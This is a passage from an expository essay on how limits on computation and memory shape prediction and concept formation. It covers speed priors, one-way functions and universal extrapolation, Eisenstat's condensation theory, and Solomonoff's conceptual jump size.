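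Levin search helps only when answers can be checked quickly. A weather forecast can't be checked until the day it predicts, and Hutter notes that reinforcement learning doesn't fit the form Levin search requires either.

### The fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with a proof and reduces the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once:

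- The first uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same answer as the specification and never takes longer than some bound $t_p$.
- The second uses another 10% to calculate those bounds for the input $x$.
- The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program currently has the lowest bound. It runs the program for one step, then starts again and runs for two steps, then four, and so on until a program finishes.

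For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound, which is usually short. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps. If there is an undiscovered method that takes only some multiple of $n^2 \log n$ steps, and a proof of its speed exists, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method, plus a constant.

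Most of that constant is the time spent finding the proof. For a proof of $L$ bits, $c_p$ is roughly $80 L^2 \cdot 2^L$. A 1,000-bit proof, about two lines of text, makes $c_p$ about $10^{309}$. The standard method takes that many steps only for tables with about $10^{103}$ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On any table that could exist, Hutter's algorithm would normally finish before it found the proof, so it would just be running the standard method. Because of the restarts and the other two processes, it could take up to five times as long as the standard method alone.

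Hutter warns that ignoring constants can be severely misleading, since it treats a constant of $10^{42}$ the same as a constant of 1. He also gives reasons for hope. The algorithm can save its place in the list of proofs instead of starting over for each input. A better theorem prover could shrink the constants, and researchers had already used Levin search on hard learning problems despite its own huge factor. These points are reasonable, but a better theorem prover needs good ideas about where to look for proofs, which Hutter's theorem doesn't provide.

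He also proves that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it. Attaching his search to the shortest specification produces such a program and makes the specification only slightly longer. The program includes none of the insights behind fast methods, yet for large enough inputs it is at most about five times slower than any of them. Insight therefore makes almost no difference to how running time grows, though a program without it has a fixed delay. If concepts make thinking faster, the benefit may lie entirely in avoiding that delay.

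### Speed priors

Instead of setting a fixed time limit, one can give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind, called a speed prior, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his version and a simpler one of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers the programs that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, differs only in having $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in the numerator, so it penalises length twice as heavily.

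A speed prior can reverse the odds between programs that make the same predictions. In the earlier example, a 900-bit simulation of particles outweighed a 920-bit program with a variable for a ball by about a million to one. If the simulation takes $10^{30}$ steps to print the agent's observations and the ball program takes $10^6$, the odds under $S_{Kt}$ are about $10^{18}$ to one in favour of the ball program.

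Penalising time reduces accuracy only slightly. For each computable source, Solomonoff induction's extra loss stays below a fixed bound. With a speed prior, the bound grows with the length of the sequence, because the prior gives the true program less weight the longer it runs. If a program of $L$ bits takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, its weight is $2^{-L}/n^2$, so the predictor's total log loss is at most $L + 2\log_2 n$ bits. For a million bits of data, the time penalty adds only about 40 bits to the bound.

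Both priors are computable, but the algorithms Filan and colleagues give for them are slow. The table summarises their results. "Fast" means the source's program, or a program that estimates its probabilities, runs in polynomial time.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in $n$ steps on a fast source with no randomness | Order $\log n$ | Order $\log n$ |
| Extra loss in $n$ steps on a fast random source | No useful bound known | At most order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
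| Time to estimate the prior of any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence from a fast program | Polynomial | Exponential |

A computer can approximate either prior in stages, as it can the universal prior, but with these two it can also tell when the missing weight is small enough to stop. With $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the upper bound on the missing weight halves at every stage. With $S_{Kt}$, the bound shrinks much more slowly, because a lot of weight could be on long programs that run only briefly.

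Ignoring smaller factors, the formulas in the proofs imply that estimating $S_{\text{Fast}}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{15}$ steps for an irregular 20-bit string and about $10^{64}$ for an irregular 100-bit one. Estimating $S_{Kt}$ takes about $2^{21{,}000{,}000}$ steps even for the 20-bit string.

Better algorithms may exist, but none can compute either prior in polynomial time. If one could, a fast program could also generate the sequence that does the opposite of what the predictor expects at each step. The predictor would be wrong at every step of that sequence, which contradicts the bound of about $\log n$ errors in the first row of the table.

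The most encouraging result in the table is $S_{\text{Fast}}$'s polynomial running time on sequences generated by fast programs. But the bound includes a factor of $2^{2\ell(p)}$, where $p$ is the program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about $10^{60}$.

A predictor can avoid this much computation if the possible sources are restricted in advance. Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source that runs within a chosen polynomial time and uses a number of program bits that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. For example, if a source could use only ten bits for a thousand observations, the predictor would have only about a thousand programs to try. This method can't handle a source with a 256-bit secret.

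### One-way functions

Whether a fast predictor could match the ideal without searching through programs depends on cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the standard definition, given in *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020), a program can compute $f(x)$ from $x$ in polynomial time. But when $x$ is random, every polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces $f(x)$, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $x$ gets longer. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

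Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, announced that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Universal extrapolation means predicting the output of an unknown process much as Solomonoff induction would, assuming only that the process runs in polynomial time.

Earlier work showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and no fast observer without the key can tell its outputs apart from coin tosses. Suppose an environment prints these outputs one after another, and its program, including the key, is 2,000 bits long. Solomonoff induction would give the correct bit a probability of one half or less no more than about 2,000 times. A fast predictor could do no better than guess, so it would make about 500,000 errors in the first million bits.

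For the other direction, suppose that one-way functions don't exist. Then fast programs can reverse any fast calculation in most cases. One such calculation is to feed a string $r$ of random bits to a universal machine, run it for $t$ steps and record the output. A predictor can reverse this calculation by finding a random $r$ that would have produced the observations so far. It then runs the machine on that $r$ a little longer to predict what comes next.

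This amounts to sampling from a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture, because random bits produce each program with a probability equal to its weight in the universal prior. The predictor performs Bayesian inference over all fast programs without listing them or calculating their weights.

The method needs a random choice among the strings that fit, but an ordinary reversing program might always return the same one. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if one-way functions don't exist, a program can also make this choice nearly at random. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as this kind of random reversal.

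### From the 1990 announcement to a proof

Impagliazzo and Levin left the details of their proofs for a final version of the paper. Hirahara and Nanashima report in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) that those details were still missing, and they give what they call the first written proof.

They also work out how much data the predictor needs. Suppose a program of $d$ bits generates the observations, and we want the predicted probabilities to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones at all but a fraction $\delta$ of the steps. The predictor then needs on the order of $d/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ observations. With $d = 1{,}000$ and both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.1, that is about a million, ignoring the constant factor.

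The result holds on average, not for every string. Some strings have a short description that only an extremely slow program can turn back into the string. Hirahara and Nanashima measure this by computational depth, roughly how many more bits a string's description needs if the program has limited time. Their predictor's running time grows exponentially with depth, but a fast process almost never produces a very deep string. The upper bound on the probability of producing such a string halves with each extra bit of depth.

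Several learning tasks are also provably equivalent. If one-way functions don't exist, fast programs can, on average, imitate an unknown process and label examples nearly as well as the best possible rule. If one-way functions do exist, fast programs can't do even slightly better than chance at learning an arbitrary function that is quick to compute, even when they can ask for its value at any point they choose. So there is no middle case in which fast programs always learn a little but never learn well.

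An agent still has to turn good predictions into actions. If a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, a predictor that guesses by drawing one sample is right only 5/9 of the time. Drawing many samples and guessing the more common result raises this to nearly 2/3. A similar method works for any choice with an immediate loss, but not for plans that cover many steps.

In Pessiland, the possible world in Hirahara and Nanashima's title, one-way functions don't exist, but problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, are still hard on average. An agent there could learn its environment quickly and still be unable to plan, because the environment might reward it for solving those hard problems. Nobody has ruled out that we live in such a world. Nanashima's *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* defines Heuristica as a world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but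 easy on average. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) construct a learning algorithm for Heuristica and prove that it avoids computationally deep strings, which are hard for every average-case method.

### The same limit on finding short descriptions

Liu and Pass prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is at least mildly hard to compute on average. A string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given polynomial time. Zimand shows in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) that one-way functions also exist if and only if some source that a fast program can sample from is hard to compress almost optimally.

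These results apply to the inductors in the bar, who found categories by looking for the shortest descriptions. If a fast program could find nearly shortest descriptions for typical data from every fast source, one-way functions, which cryptography depends on, would not exist. So if cryptography is secure, no fast version of those inductors can work for every collection of drinks that a fast process might produce.

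Time limits may also require changes to the arguments about shared information. Without time limits, describing $x$ and then $y$ takes about as many bits as describing $y$ and then $x$, a property called symmetry of information. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of this property fails on average.

For example, suppose $y = f(x)$, where $f$ is one-way and never gives two inputs the same output. A fast program can compute $y$ from $x$ without a hint, but may need a long hint to recover $x$ from $y$. With unlimited time, the two strings contain the same information. The proof of agreement in the theory of natural latents recovers a latent by running a vast number of programs, which a fast agent can't do, though this doesn't refute the theory.

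### What a fast predictor must rely on

If secure cryptography exists, no fast predictor is close to ideal in every environment that a fast process can generate. Using concepts doesn't remove this limit, and neither does a better understanding of Solomonoff induction by the predictor's designers. A fast predictor that does well must be exploiting some structure in its environments.

How much this matters depends on how closely ordinary environments resemble ciphers. An agent watching internet traffic will see many encrypted messages, which the ideal predictor could in principle learn to decode. A fast agent can treat them as noise and still do about as well as any other fast agent without the keys. A dog's behaviour is also complicated, but nobody designed it to look random.

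The equivalence with one-way functions doesn't determine which kinds of structure a fast predictor should look for. A predictor that tracks lasting objects could do well in a world of balls and walls, and one that only looks for repeated strings could do well where events repeat exactly. Neither would do better than guessing on the output of a secure cipher.

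## Why limits on memory and processing favour concepts

A fast predictor must exploit some structure in its environment, but the arguments so far don't determine how it should organise what it learns. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory of how to organise information. It describes an agent that has plenty of room to store information but is penalised for everything it looks up.

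### The information desk

At an imaginary information desk, guests ask questions from a fixed list. The clerks memorise nothing and look everything up in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The desk's use of resources is measured only by the amount of text the clerk fetches, so storage and the clerk's thinking don't count.

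Suppose the list has one question about fluid mechanics and one about population dynamics. Each full answer takes 140 pages, including the same 40 pages on differential equations. The table shows how many pages a clerk fetches under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete notebooks | 140 | 280 |
| One combined notebook | 240 | 240 |
| A separate notebook for differential equations | 140 | 240 |

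The separate notebook is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the guest asks. It also meets the definition of a concept, because a clerk can store it, recognise it by its tags and reuse it for different questions. But it works better than two complete notebooks only because some guests ask both questions.

### Why compression mixes things together

The universal prior favours programs that are short overall, regardless of how much computation they need. A short program for a weather record, for example, can blend separate facts together.

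Suppose half of all days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy and a quarter are rainy. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so a sunny day carries 1 bit and a cloudy or rainy day carries 2. Writing 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain uses exactly that many bits for each day. No code is shorter on average, and the record still lists each day's weather separately.

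If the three types are equally likely, each day carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits, and no codeword has that length. The same code now averages 1.667 bits a day. Coding five days together lowers this to 1.6, because the $3^5 = 243$ possible five-day sequences fit within the 256 strings of eight bits. Longer blocks can get closer to 1.585. But no particular bit in the block belongs to Wednesday, so anyone who wants only Wednesday's weather generally has to fetch and decode the whole block. With the simpler code and an index of where each day starts, they would need to read at most two bits of the code.

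Condensation avoids this by measuring information instead of counting whole bits. It is as if we could write the record in an alphabet of three characters, each counted as 1.585 bits. Each day would get one character, and there would be no reason to combine days.

### Latents, tags and scores

In the formal theory, the given variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ are the answers to the questions on the list. An agent can ask about anything for which it already has a variable, not only about raw observations.

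The notebooks become latents, with one latent $\Lambda_S$ for each set $S$ of questions, though most are usually empty. The tags become the contribution relation, so $\Lambda_S$ contributes to $X_i$ if question $i$ is in $S$. The latents that contribute to a variable must together contain enough information to reconstruct it.

The entropy $H(X)$ is the average amount of information in a variable, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average amount left once $Y$ is known. The conditioned score for a set of questions $A$ is the average amount of information the agent must fetch to answer them:

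$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{S \,:\, S \cap A \neq \emptyset} H\big(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_T \text{ for every } T \text{ that strictly contains } S\big)$$

The sum covers every latent that contributes to at least one question in $A$. The score counts only what a latent adds to the more widely shared latents above it, because a clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches those too. For example, the notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to repeat what is in the one on differential equations.

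Suppose a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words then come independently from that topic's list. The animals are "cat" and "dog", and the tools are "hammer" and "saw". Any one word is equally likely to be any of the four, so it carries 2 bits. Two words together carry only 3 bits because they share a topic, and all three carry 4. The table compares these minimums with the scores of three ways to store the words.

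| What the agent stores | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One latent for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The topic, and each word's place in its list | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The tags matter as much as the contents. If the topic is tagged only with the second and third words, the agent has to store the first word in full. It then has to fetch 4 bits instead of 3 to answer a question about the first two words, because it fetches the topic twice.

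### When nothing is wasted

No score can be lower than the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals this minimum for every set of questions, as in the third row of the table.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) divides any excess over the minimum into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\text{score}(A) - H(X_A) = H(\Lambda_A \mid X_A) + D_A$$

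$X_A$ is the set of answers, and $\Lambda_A$ is everything the agent fetches to produce them. The term $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_A)$ is the information the agent fetches that the answers don't contain. $D_A$ measures the statistical dependence between the latents that their arrangement by tags doesn't explain.

A perfect condensation needs both terms to be zero for every set of questions. This gives Eisenstat's two conditions:

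- Each given variable must determine every latent that contributes to it, as any one of the three words reveals the topic.
- Once we know the latents whose tags include all of $S$ and more, $\Lambda_S$ must be independent of every other latent, except those whose tags are a subset of its own.

Many sets of variables have no perfect condensation. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third variable records whether the tosses match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no latent can carry information that each of two variables reveals on its own. The agent could store all three variables, but then it has to fetch 3 bits to answer questions about all of them, although together they contain only 2. Or it could store only the two tosses, but then it has to fetch 2 bits to answer a question about the match, which contains only 1. The random point and line have no perfect condensation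 either, for the same reason that they have no natural latent.

### What two good condensations share

Suppose two agents have the same given variables, assign them the same probabilities, and have each found a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that each latent in one agent's system, combined with all the latents above it, can be computed from the corresponding combination in the other agent's system.

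The latents above must be included because agents can encode the details differently. In the word example, one agent might store whether each word comes first in its list, as "cat" and "hammer" do. Another might store whether each word is "cat" or "saw". Both systems are perfect. Knowing that a word is first in its list doesn't reveal whether it is in the second agent's pair, since "cat" is and "hammer" isn't. But once the topic is known, each fact determines the other. So the agents agree on the topic and on the topic combined with each detail, but not on the details alone.

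Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations. Information that one agent keeps in a single latent may be spread over several neighbouring latents in another agent's system. The theorem therefore bounds the uncertainty that remains about the first agent's concept given a somewhat larger collection of the second agent's latents. The bound is looser when the latents violate the independence condition more.

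### Thirty-six points in four clusters

An example with 36 points on a plane shows how the score separates models that may predict equally well. The points form four clusters in two groups of two, and the clusters within each group have centres close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals.

A sequential model generates the points one at a time, predicting each from all the earlier ones. A single-vector model, like many image generators, draws one long list of random numbers and converts it into all 36 points at once. A hierarchical model has 43 latents: one for the shape, two for the group centres, four for the cluster centres and 36 for the details of individual points. The table shows what each model has to fetch.

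| Question | Sequential | Single-vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first point | 1 latent | The whole vector | 4 latents |
| The last point | 36 latents | The whole vector | 4 latents |
| Nine points from one cluster | 9 to 36 latents | The whole vector | 12 latents |
| All 36 points | 36 latents | The whole vector | 43 latents |

The score adds up the information in the latents instead of counting them, but the pattern is similar. For all 36 points together, every model can come close to the minimum. For the first point, the sequential model is perfect. For most other small sets of points, the hierarchical model has by far the best score, because it fetches only the latents that affect those points.

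The hierarchical model still scores above the minimum. One point gives only a rough location for its cluster's centre, so the agent fetches more detail about the centre than the answer contains. Nine points locate the centre more precisely, which brings the score closer to the minimum. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations are enough to identify the latents behind them.

### Natural latents as a special case

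We can turn any natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every given variable and storing each variable separately underneath. The conditioned score counts only the details that the natural latent leaves out. If the latent satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly, the condensation is perfect. Otherwise, the excess in every score is at most the sum of the two errors. Nothing is above the natural latent, so by Eisenstat's theorem, each of two agents' natural latents can be computed from the other. This agrees with the earlier result.

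Condensation also covers cases in which no natural latent exists. For example, the three drinks that share a recipe have no natural latent if the first two also share the 300 bits that describe their chipped glasses. A condensation can store the recipe in a latent tagged with all three drinks, and the 300 bits in another tagged with the first two. The agent then fetches 10,000 bits for any one drink and 25,700 for all three, which is the minimum in each case.

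A single condensation may contain many natural latents. Suppose the latents tagged with a whole set of variables contain all the information those variables share, and the agent can recover these latents from any one of the variables. Then the latents together form a natural latent for that set. In the bar with eight drinks, one condensation could store what makes them all drinks, what drinks of each kind have in common, and what is specific to each glass.

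### Free thinking and questions chosen in advance

The clerks' thinking time is not counted, so a notebook could be a short program that takes a trillion years to print its answer. Condensation limits how much information an agent fetches but not how long the agent takes to use it. A good condensation could therefore be useless to an agent that has to act quickly.

The rule that clerks fetch every notebook tagged with any of the questions is also artificial. A clerk could treat "fluid mechanics and population dynamics" as one longer question and keep a separate notebook for it. The desk would then have notebooks of 140, 140 and 240 pages and would fetch the same number of pages as the desk with a notebook on differential equations. It would store 520 pages instead of 240, but the example puts no limit on storage. With 20 questions, this method would need about a million notebooks, one for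 each combination.

A more realistic theory would probably penalise both the memory used for storage and the processing used for retrieval. If only storage matters, it is best to compress everything together. If only retrieval matters and any combination can be looked up directly, it is best to store every answer separately. Shared concepts become useful when both matter, so a limit on memory alone isn't enough to favour them.

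The theory also starts with a list of questions without explaining where they come from. One advantage is that the list can reflect what an agent needs to know, which the theory of natural latents doesn't take into account. For example, a bar customer with a nut allergy can add "Does it contain almonds?" The disadvantage is that two agents are guaranteed to share concepts only if they already share questions.

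The choice of given variables can also hide concepts. One informal test calculated condensation scores for features inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019, treating the word at each position in a passage as a given variable. In the openings of children's stories, it found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", which carries information about several positions at once. In random passages from the web, the features were hardly better than storing each word separately. Ordinary text contains plenty of shared structure, but little of it concerns a fixed position, such as the fourth word, when the passage starts at a random place.

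Combining observations can strengthen the guarantee of agreement in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, whose error bound grows with the number of variables. They consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The bound is poor if each roll is a separate variable. It is much better if the first 500 rolls are one variable and the last 500 are another, since each half reveals the bias fairly accurately, but someone still has to choose that grouping.

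### Condensing a program

Solomonoff induction works with programs instead of probabilities over a fixed set of variables, so condensation needs an algorithmic version to apply to it directly. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes one in which a top program reproduces all the observations using a list of separate strings. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still reproduces that set, then add up the lengths of what remains. Removing a string that the program doesn't fetch must not affect its behaviour, so these strings are discrete in the sense defined earlier.

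The intended result for a picture of two red squares on a black background has one string for the general idea of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a top program that combines them. Reproducing a single red pixel takes the top program, the general idea and the details of one square, which is a lot of text for one pixel. The same three strings reproduce every pixel in that square, so the score for the whole square is close to the minimum. The concept is efficient for questions about whole squares but not single pixels.

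This version fails on a simple case. Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each toss carries about 0.88 bits of information on average, so about 881 bits should be enough to record them all. But a string that records one toss has to contain at least one bit, so recording each toss in its own string takes at least 1,000 bits. Storing the 70% figure then saves nothing, so the best condensation leaves it out. Grouping the tosses would make the figure useful again, but the agent would then have to fetch a whole group to answer a question about one toss.

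Eisenstat has a possible solution, which may be unpublished. The top program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each string counts as $-\log_2$ of its probability in bits, instead of its length. A 1 then counts as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74. For 700 ones and 300 zeros, the total is 881 bits, so the bias is worth storing even if every toss is a separate question. This version is harder to apply to an example by hand.

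### Loosening the conditions

Perfect condensation requires a single observation to determine every latent behind it, which rarely happens. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation. It requires that there are not too many latents, that a large enough share of the variables a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent, and that the independence condition nearly holds.

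His example involves a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll each from two different dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums that involve the same die reveal its bias. If each die also contributes to a sufficiently different set of observations from every other die, two agents' latents should match one to one.

The number of observations needed to identify a latent may depend on which observations they are. If the latent is the outline of a coloured region and the observations are the colours of points, a hundred points close together reveal less than a hundred spread across the picture. Eisenstat suggests replacing the simple count with a rule that reflects the geometry, but it isn't clear where that rule would come from, and two agents with different rules might not agree.

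It is also unclear how much agreement to expect between agents when structure exists at every scale. In a random walk, for example, someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One agent might store the walker's position at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different times. Both systems are valid, and their latents don't match one to one, but a few positions stored in one system nearly determine each position stored in the other. Eisenstat asks whether this weaker kind of agreement is the most we can expect, and whether it extends to physical systems such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

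He also pointed out that almost perfect condensation had no clear connection with scores. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* establishes part of that connection. If the relevant scores are within $\delta$ bits of their minimums, the reconstruction and independence conditions hold to within $\delta$ bits, though there may still be too many latents. The converse requires a stronger assumption, because some latents may contribute to a question even though the answer contains too little information to identify them, and fetching them raises the score.

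### A price on information

Condensation charges an agent for retrieving stored information. Tim Genewein and colleagues proposed a model in 2015 that charges for using information to choose an action. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(w,a)] - \lambda\, I(W;A),$$

where $U(w,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $w$, and $\lambda$ is the price of a bit. $I(W;A)$ is the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how closely the agent's actions depend on its situation. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way everywhere. If there are four equally likely situations and the agent has a different action for each, it is 2 bits.

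The best policy has a simple form:

$$p(a \mid w) \propto p(a)\, 2^{U(w,a)/\lambda}$$

The agent starts with a habit $p(a)$, which is how often it takes each action overall, and shifts towards actions with higher rewards in the current situation. A heavy penalty on processing keeps it close to its habit.

Suppose a forager is equally likely to meet a wolf, a bear, a hare or a deer. It has a specific response for each animal, which earns 10 with that animal and 0 with any other. Hiding earns 8 with a wolf or a bear, and chasing earns 8 with a hare or a deer, but both earn 0 otherwise. Staying put always earns 5. The table shows the best policy at four levels of penalty on information processing.

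| Price per bit | Best policy | Information used | Average reward before the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The right special response every time | 2 bits | 10 |
| 1 | The right special response 99.7% of the time | 1.97 bits | 9.97 |
| 3 | Hide from predators and chase prey, correctly 86% of the time | 0.43 bits | 6.91 |
| 6 | Stay put | 0 bits | 5 |

When the penalty for using information rises above about 2.1, the forager stops responding differently to wolves and bears and treats both as predators. Above about 5.3, it stops distinguishing predators from prey. The categories appear because finer distinctions no longer add enough reward to outweigh the penalty for the information they require. When the penalty is removed, the forager again distinguishes all four animals.

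Some groupings can remain even when processing information carries no penalty. If hiding had a payoff of 10 with both predators, the forager would gain nothing by distinguishing them, whatever the penalty. An unlimited agent could respond differently to each or hide from both, and its payoff would be the same. Even a tiny penalty would make hiding from both the better choice.

This result is about behaviour, so its support for the claim that limits favour concepts is clearest on the ability view. A table with four entries, two marked "hide" and two marked "chase", would produce the same actions as a program with a separate variable for predators. The model also leaves out the computation needed to work out the policy. Deciding which distinctions to ignore requires already knowing the reward for every action in every situation.

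### Structure within a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) begins with a conflict between information theory and experience. In both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, a deterministic process can't meaningfully increase the information in an object. If a short program turns $x$ into $y$, the program and $x$ together already describe $y$. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

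In chess, for example, a complete table of best moves gives an observer with unlimited time almost no information beyond the rules, because a short program can work the table out from them. An observer with one minute per move also needs knowledge that follows from the rules but takes too long to derive, such as how to judge whether a king is safe.

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a time-limited observer can extract from data. We can make this precise by adding a time limit to the two-part code. Among all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, we choose the one that minimises

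$$\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big].$$

The length of the chosen program measures the structure, and the other term measures what remains unpredictable to this observer.

For example, suppose a 900-bit program can predict a weather record exactly by simulating every particle in the air, but takes far longer than the time limit. A 100-bit program that contains only the seasonal averages runs within the limit and leaves 10,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 10,100. A 5,000-bit program with rules for storms and fronts also runs within the limit and leaves 2,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 7,000. The time-limited observer does better with the 5,000-bit program and extracts 5,000 bits of structure. With unlimited time, the 900-bit simulation would be best. The limited observer therefore needs a longer program than the one that simulates the process behind the data.

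A time limit can also keep an observer from detecting structure. To an observer with limited computing time and no key, a million bits from a pseudorandom function look like coin tosses. The observer's best model is therefore a very short program that treats nearly all the bits as noise, so the data are highly unpredictable but contain nothing the observer can learn.

This measure has the same weakness as sophistication, because it gives the length of a whole program without dividing it into parts. The 5,000-bit weather program might have a reusable storm variable, or its code might be so entangled that nobody could separate it into parts. The time limit also applies only to running the chosen program, and finding that program could take much longer.

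### An agent with no limits

An agent that can fetch all its information instantly never has to answer a question from only part of it. In the three-word example, producing all three words takes 4 bits with either a single latent or the arrangement with a separate topic, so only an agent that sometimes wants fewer words has a reason to prefer the separate topic.

The universal prior may even give more weight to the less organised version, because recording where each latent begins and ends makes a program longer. As with the particle and ball programs, no observation would change the odds between the two versions.

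These results don't prove that an unlimited agent lacks concepts. Some programs in its mixture contain them, and an observer could condense the agent's predictions even if the agent never did. If two ideal predictors gave the same probabilities to the given variables, and those variables had a perfect condensation, the observer would find corresponding concepts in both, though neither predictor would need to store them separately.

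The results for limited agents are also conditional. They identify good ways to organise information or behaviour under particular limits on memory and processing, but they don't show that a learning process will find them. An agent that faces only a few kinds of question might do just as well by storing a separate answer for each. None of the three approaches counts the computation needed to find a good set of latents, policy or program, and for a fast agent that search could take more computation than anything else.

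## Learned concepts as a way to shorten search

A learner can shorten its search by reusing parts of solutions it has already found. Solomonoff worked for decades on plans for a machine that would do this. *LevinSearch79* (1979), a set of his notes, outlines a "thinking machine" that would solve an ordered series of prediction problems. By 1989, according to his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he planned to start with a machine that had a small set of concepts and train it on carefully designed problems of increasing difficulty.

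### Conceptual jump size

In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), Solomonoff compares searching for a solution to betting. At an imaginary gambling house, every bet has the same prize, but prices and chances of winning differ. To spend as little as possible before winning, a gambler should always take the bet with the best chance per dollar. Suppose one bet costs \$10 and wins half the time, and another costs \$1 and wins one time in ten. Taking the \$1 bet first costs \$10 on average, because the gambler pays for the \$10 bet only nine times out of ten. Taking the \$10 bet first costs \$10.50 on average.

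In a search for a program, each candidate is a bet. Its price is the time it takes to generate and test, and its chance of winning is the probability the learner gives it in advance. Levin search tries candidates in roughly the order this rule recommends. If a solution takes time $T$ to test and has probability $P$, the earlier limit on the search becomes, up to a small constant factor,

$$\text{conceptual jump size} = \frac{T}{P}.$$

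Solomonoff chose the name by analogy with human problem solving. A problem can be a large jump for one learner and a small one for another, because $P$ depends on what the learner already knows. A faster computer reduces $T$, but a useful concept can raise $P$ by a much larger factor.

Solomonoff also argued that this search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method, provided that the probabilities contain everything the learner knows about the problem. He warned readers not to conclude that this solves most of artificial intelligence, since a person or a learning process still has to put that knowledge into the probabilities.

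### What a library saves and what it costs

Suppose a programming language has 32 basic instructions, so each takes 5 bits to specify. The solution to a problem has four parts of two instructions each, for a total of 40 bits. There are $2^{40}$ programs of that length, or about a trillion. At a million tests a second, a learner would take about 13 days to test them all.

Now suppose the learner has a library of 16 named parts that includes the four it needs. Choosing one part takes 4 bits, so choosing four takes 16 bits, and the solution is one of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations. That is about 17 million times fewer, and the search takes less than a tenth of a second.

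This calculation assumes that the learner uses only the library. If it also keeps the basic instructions, it has to divide its probability between them and the library, so every program that doesn't use the library becomes less probable. The table compares the solution above with a program of eight basic instructions that match nothing in the library.

| Chance that the next item comes from the library | Solution made of four library parts | Program of eight basic instructions |
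|---|---|---|
| No library | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| 1/8 | 28 bits | 41.5 bits |
| 1/2 | 20 bits | 48 bits |
| 7/8 | 16.8 bits | 64 bits |

Each extra bit doubles the search. With a chance of 1/2, finding the first program takes about a millionth of the work it would take without a library, but finding the second takes 256 times as much. With a chance of 7/8, finding the second takes about 17 million times as much. A library therefore saves work overall only if future problems resemble past ones.

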